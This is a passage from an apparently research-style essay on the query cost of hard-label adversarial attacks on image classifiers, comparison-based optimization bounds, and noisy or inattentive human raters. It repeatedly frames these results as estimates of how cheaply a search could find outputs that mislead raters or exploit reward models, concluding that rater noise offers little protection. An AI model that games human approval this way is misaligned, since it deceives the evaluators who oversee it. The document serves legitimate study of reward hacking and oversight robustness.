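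(1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / d.

The ImageNet pictures in one of their experiments have 3 × 299 × 299 = 268,203 values. With 200 queries, the formula gives 127.7 / 268,203, or about 0.0005, which means a cosine of 0.02 and an angle of nearly 89 degrees. This estimate is barely better than a random direction, but it still leads slightly downhill.

Suppose the attacker instead varies only a coarse grid of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 values and stretches it to the size of the image. If the whole gradient lies in this smaller space, the same 200 queries give a squared cosine of 127.7 / 9,408, or about 0.014, and so a cosine of 0.12. Reaching that cosine in the full space would take about 5,700 queries. The effective dimension, meaning the number of independent directions in which a search varies its candidates, therefore determines how many queries the attacker needs. The number of pixels matters only if the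 attacker varies them all independently.

The saving depends on which subspace the attacker chooses. The squared cosine is multiplied by the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. The coarse grid has 3.5% of the dimensions, so it helps only if it contains more than 3.5% of the squared length. A random subspace of that size would contain 3.5% on average, so the attacker would gain nothing.

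Neighboring pixels in an image tend to have similar values, and the gradients of image classifiers tend to be smooth in the same way, so patterns that vary slowly across a picture are more likely to change the label than fine random speckle. A 2019 version of Boundary Attack therefore drew its sideways steps from Perlin noise, a smooth random texture. QEBA, from 2020, extended HopSkipJumpAttack with subspaces built from coarse grids, low frequencies or typical features of images. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Inception-v4, QEBA reduced the mean L2 distance to 16.54 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJumpAttack reduced it to 44.53.

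Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, report an experiment that separates the benefit of the prior knowledge from that of having fewer dimensions. Their attack builds a statistical model of which changes are likely to succeed and queries the most promising one. It searched either 864 low-frequency patterns or about as many random ones. With up to 1,000 queries and an L2 limit of 20, it fooled ResNet-50 on 66.7% of images with the low-frequency patterns and 33.3% with the random ones. The limit was generous, allowing a typical change of about 0.05 per pixel value. In the same test, low frequencies also raised Sign-OPT's success rate from 43.5% to 56.0%.

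Knowing that classifiers rely heavily on edges helps with targeted attacks. In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) start from an image of the desired class, keep its edges and blend the smooth areas toward the original. On four ImageNet networks, this cut the distance between the two images by 60% after an average of 251 queries, while the next best attack needed 845. The advantage was mostly a faster start. On ResNet-50, a standard attack that took over from the edge method had a median L2 distance of 4.01 after 20,000 queries, compared with 4.19 without the head start.

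Attackers can also take directions from a substitute network. In Xu and colleagues' PARS-OPT, the gradients of one or two substitutes join the random directions, and labels from the real target determine how much weight each gets. A poor substitute therefore wastes some queries but doesn't misdirect the search for long. Substitutes help less when their architecture differs greatly from the target's. Combining two kinds of prior knowledge can also weaken the attack. When Xu and colleagues confined the random directions of PARS-OPT with two substitutes to the coarse grid, the mean distance after 2,000 queries rose from 9.91 to 20.52.

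All this knowledge is about images and image classifiers. A search for answers that mislead raters would need knowledge of which changes to a text are likely to affect approval, and a reward model could supply some of it.

### How far query counts have fallen

The table gives the number of queries that different attacks needed to reach roughly similar L2 distances on ImageNet images. The figures are comparable only within one set of tests, because papers use different networks, image sizes and averages. Chen and colleagues report medians, while Xu and colleagues report means.

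| Goal | Attack | Network | Queries | L2 distance | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack (2017) | ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2.71 | Chen and colleagues |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) | ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 2.30 | Chen and colleagues |
| Any wrong label | HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) | Inception-v4 | 10,000 | 11.65 | Xu and colleagues |
| Any wrong label | QEBA (2020) | Inception-v4 | 4,000 | 8.08 | Xu and colleagues |
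| Any wrong label | PARS-OPT, two substitutes (2025) | Inception-v4 | 2,000 | 9.91 | Xu and colleagues |
| One chosen label | HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) | Inception-v4 | 20,000 | 19.52 | Xu and colleagues |
| One chosen label | ARS-OPT with coarse grid (2025) | Inception-v4 | 8,000 | 19.62 | Xu and colleagues |

Better use of each answer cut the number of queries about fourfold between 2017 and 2019. Prior knowledge has since cut it a further fivefold or so for attacks that accept any wrong label. If the two reductions carry over from one network to the other, an attack that once took 20,000 queries now takes about 1,000.

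ARS-OPT, the method behind the last row, also uses momentum. It keeps a running average of earlier moves and estimates the gradient a little ahead of the current direction. On Inception-v4 without the coarse grid, ARS-OPT beat Sign-OPT in targeted attacks, with a mean distance of 12.69 against 16.28 after 20,000 queries, but was slightly behind in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries. Adding the grid helped more, reducing the targeted distance from 12.69 to 7.38.

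These results from December 2025 are a fair guide to how many queries current attacks need and how much they change the input. When any wrong label would do, the best attack had a mean L2 distance of 3.05 after 10,000 queries, or about 0.006 per pixel value. Targeted attacks still needed more queries and larger changes, with the best reaching a distance of 7.38 after 20,000 queries, or about 0.014 per pixel value.

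Some models also take more queries to fool. Xu and colleagues tested attacks on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the label while typically altering each pixel value by less than about 0.03. PARS-OPT with two substitutes succeeded on 78.8% of images within 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT without substitutes on 30.7% and Sign-OPT on 19.4%. Prior knowledge from the substitutes raised the success rate more than the choice of search method did.

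Work on attacks that need fewer queries has continued in 2026. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes an attack that chooses its first direction from the frequencies in the original image, before making any queries. It then flips signs in groups that follow the pattern of that direction, because a rigid block can contain pixels that should move in opposite ways, and their effects cancel. It outperformed earlier attacks most when few queries were allowed. *GuidedRay* (September 2026), a targeted attack, uses a measure of diversity to help choose its directions.

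### What hiding the scores achieved

Attacks still worked without scores or gradients, but they needed more queries. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJumpAttack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to get as close to the original image as attacks that could see the whole network. On ImageNet, the untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries to do the same. The targeted version didn't get as close within 25,000 queries, but its images had the chosen label and kept getting closer to the original.

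Boundary Attack also fooled commercial systems. Brendel and colleagues ran it on two of Clarifai's online services, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the top label each service returned. The services were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise, but most looked almost identical to the originals.

Hard-label attacks defeated some defenses that had stopped attackers with full access. Training a network with defensive distillation leaves its gradients close to zero, so the fast gradient sign method fails against it. Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fooled a distilled network with changes only slightly larger than an ordinary network required. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on a classifier that adds random noise to its input before deciding. The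 noise made the binary search less reliable and slowed the attack slightly, but within 2,000 queries it still succeeded on 82% of digits while changing no pixel value by more than 0.3.

Adversarial training, which means training the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly, was the only defense that held up in their tests. With the same distance limit of 0.3, HopSkipJumpAttack fooled the adversarially trained digit classifier on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries. A standard attack with full access to the gradients fooled it on 7.4%, so the attacker's lack of information can't explain the low success rate. Adversarial training had removed most of the errors within that distance, while hiding the scores doesn't remove them.

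## How many exact comparisons it takes to find an optimum

The query counts for hard-label attacks come from experiments on particular classifiers. Optimization theory gives guarantees for every function of a given kind, and some of them apply to searches that use only comparisons. In the simplest case, the rater never makes an error. As before, outputs are points in a space of d dimensions, and the searcher can ask the rater to compare any two of them. Optimization problems are conventionally written as minimization, so let F = −f be approval with its sign reversed. The output the rater likes best then minimizes F.

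The strongest guarantees assume that F is convex and smooth. F is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This means that a point that no small step can improve is a global minimum. F is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance, which rules out kinks and jumps.

Two more quantities affect the difficulty: the distance R within which the starting point has a minimum, and the error ε that the searcher will accept in the final value of F. Richtárik and Mahran combine all three into a relative accuracy,

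A = LR² / ε.

Under these assumptions, F starts at most LR²/2 above its minimum. With A = 100, the final error can be at most LR²/100, so the search has to reduce the worst possible starting error 50-fold. A does not depend on the units of F or of distance.

### A fast method that uses only comparisons

In November 2026, Richtárik and Mahran proved that a number of comparisons of the order of

√A [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

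is enough. Without the constant and the logarithms, this is d√A. Algorithms that see exact values of F also need about d√A of them when A lies between 32 and d², so in that range the one-bit answers cost only a logarithmic factor.

The hard part was getting √A instead of A. Plain gradient descent can take a number of steps proportional to A. Accelerated methods, which reuse information from earlier steps, need only about √A, but they depend on the gradient's length, which comparisons don't reveal. The new method repeats three operations that don't require the gradient's length.

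The first operation estimates the gradient's direction by comparing the current point with points a tiny step away. Suppose the gradient is (3, −4), which the searcher doesn't know. One comparison per axis shows that F rises along the first and falls along the second. To find the steeper axis, the searcher steps downhill along the first and equally far uphill along the second. F rises, so the second is steeper. The searcher then steps uphill along the first axis and b times as far downhill along the second. F rises for b = 0.5 and falls for b = 1, so the first slope is between 0.5 and 1 times as steep as the second, and each further comparison halves that interval. These comparisons can't determine the gradient's length, since a gradient of (300, −400) would give the same answers.

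In d dimensions, finding the signs and the steepest axis takes 2d − 1 comparisons, and each of the other d − 1 axes then needs its own series of halvings. *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, a 2024 paper, proved that no method can reduce the total number of comparisons by more than a constant factor. Checking a proposed direction takes far fewer comparisons, and according to the same paper, that number does not grow with d.

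The method then runs a line search, looking for the lowest point in the direction opposite to the estimated gradient. Because F is convex, comparing two neighboring points in the middle of a segment shows which half contains the lowest point. Ordinary gradient descent would move a distance of G/L along the same line, where G is the gradient's length. The lowest point on the line is at least as good, so with an exact direction and an exact search, F falls by at least G²/(2L), even though the searcher never learns G.

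The third operation makes the method fast. It keeps a running total of all the unit directions so far, called the memory vector, and looks for the lowest point in a plane. The plane passes through the starting point of the whole search and contains both the result of the line search and the direction of the memory vector. At the lowest point of a plane, the gradient is at right angles to it. Each new direction is therefore at right angles to the running total, and by Pythagoras's theorem the total has length √K after K rounds, whereas K unit vectors pointing the same way would add up to K. If Δ is the remaining gap between F and its minimum in a given round, the proof turns this slow growth into the inequality

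Δ₀/G₀ + Δ₁/G₁ + … + Δ_{K−1}/G_{K−1} ≤ R√K.

The gap divided by the steepness is then at most R/√K on average. While the gap is large, the gradients must be steep, and steep gradients produce large drops in the line search. The gap after K rounds is therefore at most 2LR²/K².

With exact directions and searches, 15 rounds are enough for A = 100. The comparison version uses approximate directions and searches and runs for 100 rounds. It requires L and R in advance and cannot detect when it has reached the required accuracy. At A = 100, each plane search must come within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the lowest value. No human rater could distinguish outputs that close, so the count applies to an ideal judge, and wrong answers would require more comparisons.

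Earlier comparison methods for convex functions needed many more queries. The table gives the growth rates that Richtárik and Mahran list, but leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Comparisons grow as | For d = 1,000 and A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | d⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Cutting planes | d² | 1 million |
| Normalized descent | dA | 100,000 |
| Normalized subspace method (2026) | d√A | 10,000 |

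A 2024 method had already achieved acceleration, but only for strongly convex functions, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Its analysis also assumed perfect line searches. At about the same time as the new method, an automated research system called LongTails produced one with nearly the same bound.

Cutting-plane methods are still better when the searcher wants very high accuracy. They keep a region that must contain the minimum and repeatedly discard the uphill part. The number of comparisons they need depends on A only through logarithms, so they need fewer than the accelerated method once A exceeds d². If the searcher uses the better method in each range, the number of comparisons grows as d times the smaller of d and √A.

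### Why no comparison method can do much better

The matching lower bound follows from a lower bound on the number of exact values needed. The values F(x) and F(y) determine the comparison between x and y, so an algorithm that succeeds with T comparisons can also succeed with 2T exact values. If the task requires at least N exact values, it therefore requires at least N/2 comparisons.

The limit for exact values comes from Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*. For A of at least 32, they proved that any algorithm with a success rate of at least two thirds on every smooth convex function needs at least

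(d / 4096) × min(d, √A)

exact values. It may use random choices, unlimited computation and queries at any point. Halving the number gives the limit for comparisons.

The hard cases are quadratic functions, bowls whose stretch and tilt the algorithm doesn't know. Each exact value gives one measurement of the bowl's shape, and in many dimensions that shape has many unknowns. The bound stops growing at d² because a quadratic in d dimensions has only (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for d = 1,000. That many well-chosen values determine the function, so the algorithm can then calculate the minimum without further queries.

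An exact value can have infinitely many digits and a comparison returns only one bit, yet the extra digits help surprisingly little. The lack of gradients adds far more queries. An algorithm that receives gradients can solve the smooth convex problem with about √A queries in any dimension d. Without gradients, an algorithm needs about d times as many, whether it receives exact values or comparisons.

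The number of queries is also high when functions need not be smooth. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, studied convex functions that may have kinks but whose values change by at most one unit per unit of distance. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of d²/log d exact function values to reach an error of a small constant divided by √d. A method from 1996 needs at most about d² log² d, so the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors. With gradients, on the order of d queries are enough for the same accuracy.

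In the proof, an opponent answers each query without choosing a function in advance. The candidates are maximums of d/2 linear functions with partly hidden slopes, and the opponent's answers keep many sets of slopes possible. After too few queries, two functions still fit all the answers, and their minimums are so far apart that no single output is good enough for both. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, an OpenAI model, found the argument, and Kerger checked a proof of the near-quadratic bound in the Lean proof language. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a near-optimal bound that also covers randomized algorithms.

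Kerger's lower bound also applies to comparisons, by the same halving argument. The 1996 method does not necessarily work with comparisons, because it uses the values themselves.

### What dimension does to the count

The next table fixes A at 100 and varies the dimension d. The second column is d√A, without constants or logarithms. The third counts the comparisons that Richtárik and Mahran's method, as they specify it, would use to estimate directions over its 100 rounds. It leaves out the line and plane searches, which use a number of comparisons per round that does not depend on d. The last column gives the proved minimum for any comparison method. It comes from a second bound by Dorn and colleagues, 5d/16 exact values, which is larger than the square-root bound at this accuracy.

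| Dimension d | d√A | Direction estimates in the method | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 19,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.4 million | 157 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 270 million | 15,625 |

The last two columns are far apart, so the theory is much more informative about how the number of comparisons grows than about how many any one search needs. A hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies d√A by 100, while the same increase in accuracy multiplies it by only 10. At one comparison a minute, a million comparisons would take one full-time rater about eight years.

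### When approval is not convex

Human approval may not have the shape these results require. Comparisons determine F only up to an increasing rescaling, so it would be enough for some rescaled version of F to be convex and smooth. But even then, an output halfway between two others could never be worse than the worse of the two, and raters could easily contradict this. For example, the point halfway between a good sonnet and a good limerick, in whatever numerical encoding is used, may well be a bad poem.

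Text also consists of separate strings, not a continuous space. Without any structure, finding the best of N strings takes N − 1 comparisons, because every other string has to lose at least once. Structure can greatly reduce this number. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) considers items described by lists of numbers and scored by a weighted sum of those numbers, where the searcher doesn't know the weights. The searcher can then find the best item with about k log k log N comparisons, where k measures the complexity of the set. For a million items and k = 10, this is about 660, ignoring the constant and using base-2 logarithms. Human approval might be close to a weighted sum of some features of an answer, but that is an assumption about raters, just as convexity is.

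Without convexity, local search is guaranteed to find only a stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero and small changes make little difference. This may be the best output, a mediocre one with no better neighbors, or a saddle point between two peaks. An existing method tries random steps and uses comparisons to keep the best point. If F is smooth, it needs on the order of d/s² comparisons on average to reach a gradient no longer than s. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another method for functions whose curvature also changes gradually. It needs about d²/s^1.5 comparisons, which is fewer only when s is very small. For d = 1,000, s would have to be below one millionth, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods visit a stationary point at some stage, but the searcher can't tell which visited point it was, because comparisons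 don't measure the gradient's length.

Using exact values instead of comparisons would not reduce the number of queries much below d/s². Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that in sufficiently high dimensions even randomized algorithms need on the order of d/s² exact values. Their proof uses hard functions with about 1/s² stages, each with a new hidden direction that takes on the order of d values to find. An algorithm can't reuse one direction throughout, so the number of values needed per stage is multiplied by the number of stages.

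Some algorithms need more queries when a function has kinks. Ding and Yuan (2026) proved in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity* that, for functions that are neither smooth nor convex, deterministic algorithms can need a number of queries exponential in d to find even an approximately stationary point, once the tolerance is small enough. Randomized algorithms that see function values need a number of queries only proportional to d. Approval of text can change more abruptly than any of these functions, as when adding "not" reverses an answer.

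A guarantee of finding the global optimum is out of reach in high dimensions. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives a short proof for functions on a cube with sides of length 1, whose values change by at most L when no coordinate changes by more than 1. Divide the cube into equal small boxes and answer every query with zero. If there are fewer queries than boxes, at least one box has had no query, and the function could have a dip there that the algorithm missed. To get within ε of the minimum, an algorithm therefore needs at least

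(L / 2ε)^d

exact values. Even if ε is a quarter of the largest possible difference in F, this is 2^d, or 1,024 for d = 10 and more than 10³⁰ for d = 100. If the searcher has no limit on how fast F varies, then no number of queries is enough, according to *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (2024).

Even without convexity, using one-bit comparisons instead of exact values increases the number of queries only modestly. For smooth functions, the number of comparisons needed to find a stationary point is of the same order as the number of exact values needed. A global search that tries every point on a grid needs only comparisons, because it only has to keep track of the best point so far. In every case, the number of queries grows with the dimension d, at least in proportion to d for stationary points and exponentially for guaranteed global optima.

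These limits protect raters less than they appear to. The exponential bound depends on a dip that can't be detected from any other answer, and approval is probably more regular than that. Exploiting raters also doesn't require finding the output they like best, just as a hard-label attack doesn't need the smallest possible change. PARS-OPT fooled classifiers with a few thousand queries on images of 268,203 values, whereas the careful direction estimate described above would take more than 500,000 comparisons there before it began to measure the slopes. The attack used rough directions and prior knowledge of where to look. Some comparison methods, such as *Gradientless Descent*, can also need fewer comparisons when F varies in only a few directions. For a language model, the relevant d is therefore the effective dimension of the search, which may be far smaller than one would expect from the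 number of possible texts.

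## What noisy and inattentive raters add to the cost

The counts for exact comparisons assume a rater who never errs. With a real rater, one wrong answer can make a binary search discard the half containing its target, and the search never returns to that half. The number of extra comparisons needed to guard against this depends on when raters err. They may err equally often on every pair, mostly on pairs that are nearly equal, or mostly on pairs whose real difference takes effort to see.

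### Errors at a constant rate

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, however close the two outputs are. If p is above 1/2 and the errors are independent, the searcher can ask the same question r times and take the majority answer. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by r(2p − 1) on average, and the random scatter in that lead is at most about √r. The lead clearly exceeds the scatter only when r is several times 1/(2p − 1)², so the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(p − 1/2)². Raters who are right 60% of the time need four times as many repetitions as raters who are right 70% of the time, and raters who are right 55% of the time need 16 times as many.

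Richtárik and Mahran used majority votes to extend their accelerated method to noisy comparisons. If the method makes up to N comparisons and the searcher accepts a 5% risk that any majority is wrong, each comparison needs about

r = ln(20N) / (2(p − 1/2)²)

repetitions. N appears in the formula because a longer search has more chances to go wrong. For d = 1,000 and A = 100, the direction estimates alone take 2.4 million comparisons. With p = 0.7, r is about 220, which brings the total to more than 500 million answers.

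Richtárik and Mahran's result doesn't cover persistent errors, such as a rater misreading a pair the same way every time. It also doesn't cover error rates that approach 50% as the two options get closer in value.

### Errors that grow as the options get closer

People find close comparisons harder than clear ones. Jamieson and colleagues built this into their comparison oracle, which gives the right answer with probability at least

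1/2 + min{δ₀, μ |F(x) − F(y)|^(κ−1)}.

Here δ₀ caps the guaranteed advantage over a coin toss, μ sets how fast that advantage grows with the gap, and κ sets the shape of the growth. When κ = 1, the error rate has a constant upper bound, and when κ = 2, the guaranteed advantage shrinks in proportion as the gap narrows.

Both standard models of human comparison have κ = 2. In Thurstone's 1927 model, the rater perceives each output's value with normally distributed noise and picks the output that seems better. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a right answer on a close pair is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the gap in value. With a gap of 1, the majority vote of 11 answers is right 95% of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 1,080 answers with a gap of 0.1 and about 4,330 with a gap of 0.05.

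This means the end of a search takes many comparisons, because the remaining candidates are nearly equal. Jamieson and colleagues proved limits for strongly convex functions. The table shows the remaining error in F after T comparisons, omitting most constants and logarithms.

| | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No method can guarantee less than | exp(−cT/d) | √(d/T) |
| Their method achieves | exp(−c√(T/d)) | d√(d/T) |

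When κ is above 1, the error after T comparisons falls as T to the power −1/(2(κ − 1)). With κ = 2, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons, and reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as many. With κ = 1.5, halving it takes only twice as many.

The proof of the lower bound uses a large family of bowls whose lowest points lie at different corners of a tiny cube. Any two of these bowls differ very little at every point the searcher may query, so each answer provides information proportional to the square of that difference. Telling the bowls apart takes information proportional to d. The searcher therefore needs about d divided by the squared difference in queries, which gives the √(d/T) in the table.

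Their method searches along one randomly chosen axis at a time and repeats each question until the answer is clear. Near the function's lowest point, this could go on forever because two points may have exactly the same value. To avoid this, the method samples several equally spaced points. If two neighboring points have equal values, strong convexity guarantees that the next one differs by some minimum amount.

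As Richtárik and Mahran point out, these lower bounds assume that all queries stay within a bounded region. Without that limit, a searcher could sometimes widen a small gap by comparing points farther out. For example, F(x) = (x − 0.01)² has its minimum slightly to the right of zero. Comparing x = 1 with x = −1 gives a gap of 0.04, and a Bradley-Terry rater would be right 51% of the time. Comparing x = 100 with x = −100 gives a gap of 4, and the rater would be right 98% of the time. With text, this would mean learning about good answers by comparing two terrible ones, but approval is unlikely to follow such a regular curve for answers that bad.

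Asking for scores instead of comparisons would not change the rate. Jamieson and colleagues proved that with noisy scores the error still can't fall faster than √(d/T) multiplied by the size of the noise. When two outputs are close, most of the difference between their scores is noise, which the searcher has to average away. Halving the noise in an average takes four times as many scores. A Thurstone comparison is the sign of the difference between two noisy scores. For close pairs, keeping only the sign multiplies the number of repetitions needed by about π/2, or 1.6, however small the gap. Noisy gradients would help much more, since with them halving the error takes only about twice as many queries.

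### What label flips do to an attack

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on handwritten digits from MNIST, with a classifier that gives wrong labels at random. The attack alternates binary searches with gradient estimates. The table gives the median size of the change needed to reach the decision boundary, as a typical change per pixel value.

| Labels flipped | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
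|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Flipping one label in 20 made the attack's changes almost four times as large. Most of the damage probably comes from the binary search. On MNIST, HopSkipJumpAttack needs about 15 queries to locate the boundary precisely enough, and the chance that all 15 labels are right is 46%. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label helped, but this used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse when 10% of labels were flipped.

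PopSkipJump, their adapted attack, replaces the binary search with a running estimate of where the boundary lies, how gradually the labels change across it and how noisy they are. It queries the point whose label should be most informative, then updates the estimate. It stops when another query would save less than one query in the gradient estimate that follows.

The attack then calculates how many labels that gradient estimate needs. Let C be the cosine wanted between the estimated and true gradients, and let ν be the fraction of labels flipped. If the attacker starts exactly on a sharp boundary, the number of queries is about

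n = (π/2) × [C² / (1 − C²)] × (d − 1) / (1 − 2ν)².

Suppose the attacker wants C = 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Then C²/(1 − C²) is 1/3, and the attacker needs 0.52(d − 1) queries with exact labels. If 30% of labels are flipped (ν = 0.3), (1 − 2ν)² is 0.16, so the number of queries rises by a factor of 1/0.16 = 6.25. For d = 10, the attacker needs about 5 queries with exact labels and 29 with flips. For d = 1,000, it needs 523 and 3,269.

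This factor depends on rater accuracy in the same way as the number of repetitions in majority voting, because 1 − 2ν equals 2p − 1. But it is far smaller than the 220 repetitions per comparison in the earlier example, where raters were also right 70% of the time. Those repetitions were meant to make every answer correct, whereas a gradient estimate only requires the errors to cancel on average.

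Errors that depend on the gap also require more comparisons here. If a Bradley-Terry rater compares the current output with slightly altered copies whose approval typically differs from its own by 0.2, the same calculation gives about 33(d − 1) comparisons for a cosine of 0.5, or 33,000 for d = 1,000. Halving the size of the alterations raises this to about 133,000. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues faced the same problem with classifiers whose labels change gradually across the boundary, and made the alterations roughly 200 times larger on MNIST than HopSkipJumpAttack does. The curvature of the boundary limits how large an attacker can make them.

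In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump did about as well against randomized classifiers as HopSkipJumpAttack did against the same classifiers without the randomness. But it needed more queries, and at high noise levels an attack could take a million. A human rater can't answer that many in minutes, as a classifier can.

### When raters miss the difference

A rater can also miss a difference that is large. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, modeled this with an idea from economics called rational inattention, which holds that people pay a cost for information and therefore gather only some of it. In the model, the log-odds that a rater prefers x to y are

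η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after weighing everything relevant. The attention multiplier β determines how strongly that difference affects the answer. The default term η covers influences unrelated to Δ, such as a habit of choosing the first or the better-formatted response. With η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a rater compares two accurate summaries of an article, one slightly clearer than the other, with Δ = 0.3 and β = 1. In another pair, one summary contains an invented figure that the rater could find only by checking the article, so Δ = 3 but β = 0.1. With no default, the better summary wins 57% of the time in both cases. Xing describes the first pair as hard to compare because the summaries are close, and the second because the difference is hidden. A standard reward model treats both as small differences in quality.

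To identify the better output with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 3.24/(β²δ²) labels, where δ is the size of the true difference. Doubling β, the attention, therefore helps as much as collecting four times as many labels, and if β is zero, no number of labels is enough. For either pair of summaries, the minimum is 36 labels. If raters gave full attention to the invented figure, a single label would be right 95% of the time.

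Raters' defaults can reverse the result. If the summary with the invented figure is also more fluent, and its fluency gives it an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, the accurate summary wins only 45% of the time. More labels would then make the developers more confident in the wrong answer. When defaults follow a consistent ranking, such as a general taste for a certain format, a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the answers perfectly, and the taste becomes part of the reward.

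Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank outputs wrongly, even when there are no defaults and most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because the difference is easy to see. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by their total wins. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, so the reward model ranks B first.

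Xing proved that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and defaults. For any ranking of the outputs, some set of defaults would explain the same data. A larger reward model trained on more comparisons of the same kind would not solve this.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. In 31,854 comparisons, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and their sensitivity to the same physical difference varied sixfold. Since information per label grows with the square of sensitivity (β²), one answer from the most sensitive participant could carry as much information as about 36 from the least sensitive on a close pair. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds on the clearest pairs, so they indicated something about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Developers could also record response times when collecting preference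 data, though a rater who never notices a flaw may not slow down.

Xing also found that giving each model a single score doesn't fully explain the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The discrepancy was small but larger than chance would explain, and mixing different prompts and voters could have produced it.

### How often raters agree

People don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". This would fit with errors becoming more common as the options get closer, but the samples are too small to establish it.

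Agreement between people varies with the task. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three raters agreed on 57.6% of comparisons on average, and one pair of raters did no better than chance. Agreement was higher for research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with more agreement on law and science than on arts and daily life. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI evaluation, professionals comparing work in their own field agreed only 71% of the time, even though they took more than an hour per comparison.

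In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare responses from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. In 200 cases, Wu then secretly swapped in the response the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Many evidently had only a weak sense of which response they had chosen, though this doesn't show that their original choices were random.

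These rates allow a rough estimate of how many more comparisons are needed because of random errors. If two raters are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability a = p² + (1 − p)². Then (2p − 1)² = 2a − 1, so errors multiply the number of comparisons needed for a gradient estimate by 1/(2a − 1).

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied p | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
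| Same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Emotional conversations (*AttuneBench*) | 57.6% | 69% | 6.6 |
| New participants and existing labels (Wu) | 56.1% | 67% | 8.2 |
| Research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*) | 71.4% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 82% | 2.4 |

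Typical rater disagreement multiplies the number of queries by two to eight for a search that averages its answers, which is not much protection. This estimate is optimistic for the searcher because it uses the error rate on ordinary pairs, while small alterations produce much more similar pairs, which are harder to judge.

Agreement rates are also an imperfect measure of error. Some disagreement reflects different tastes rather than mistakes, and agreement rates don't detect mistakes that all raters make. Published datasets can look more consistent than their raters were. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) credits its high reliability partly to removing outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found real disagreement on 24% of examples in HelpSteer2, the earlier version of that dataset, not counting those where raters had at most slight preferences.

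### Shared bias and hidden flaws

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, separate random errors from shifts that many raters share. They suggest that stressful working conditions might change what raters reward. If such effects are independent and centered on a stable preference, they average out. If they mostly push in one direction, averaging does not remove them, and the reward model learns them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the hypothesis about stress, but the statistical argument applies to any shared influence.

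Correlated errors also make a dataset effectively smaller. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 answers is only about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions would hardly improve that precision.

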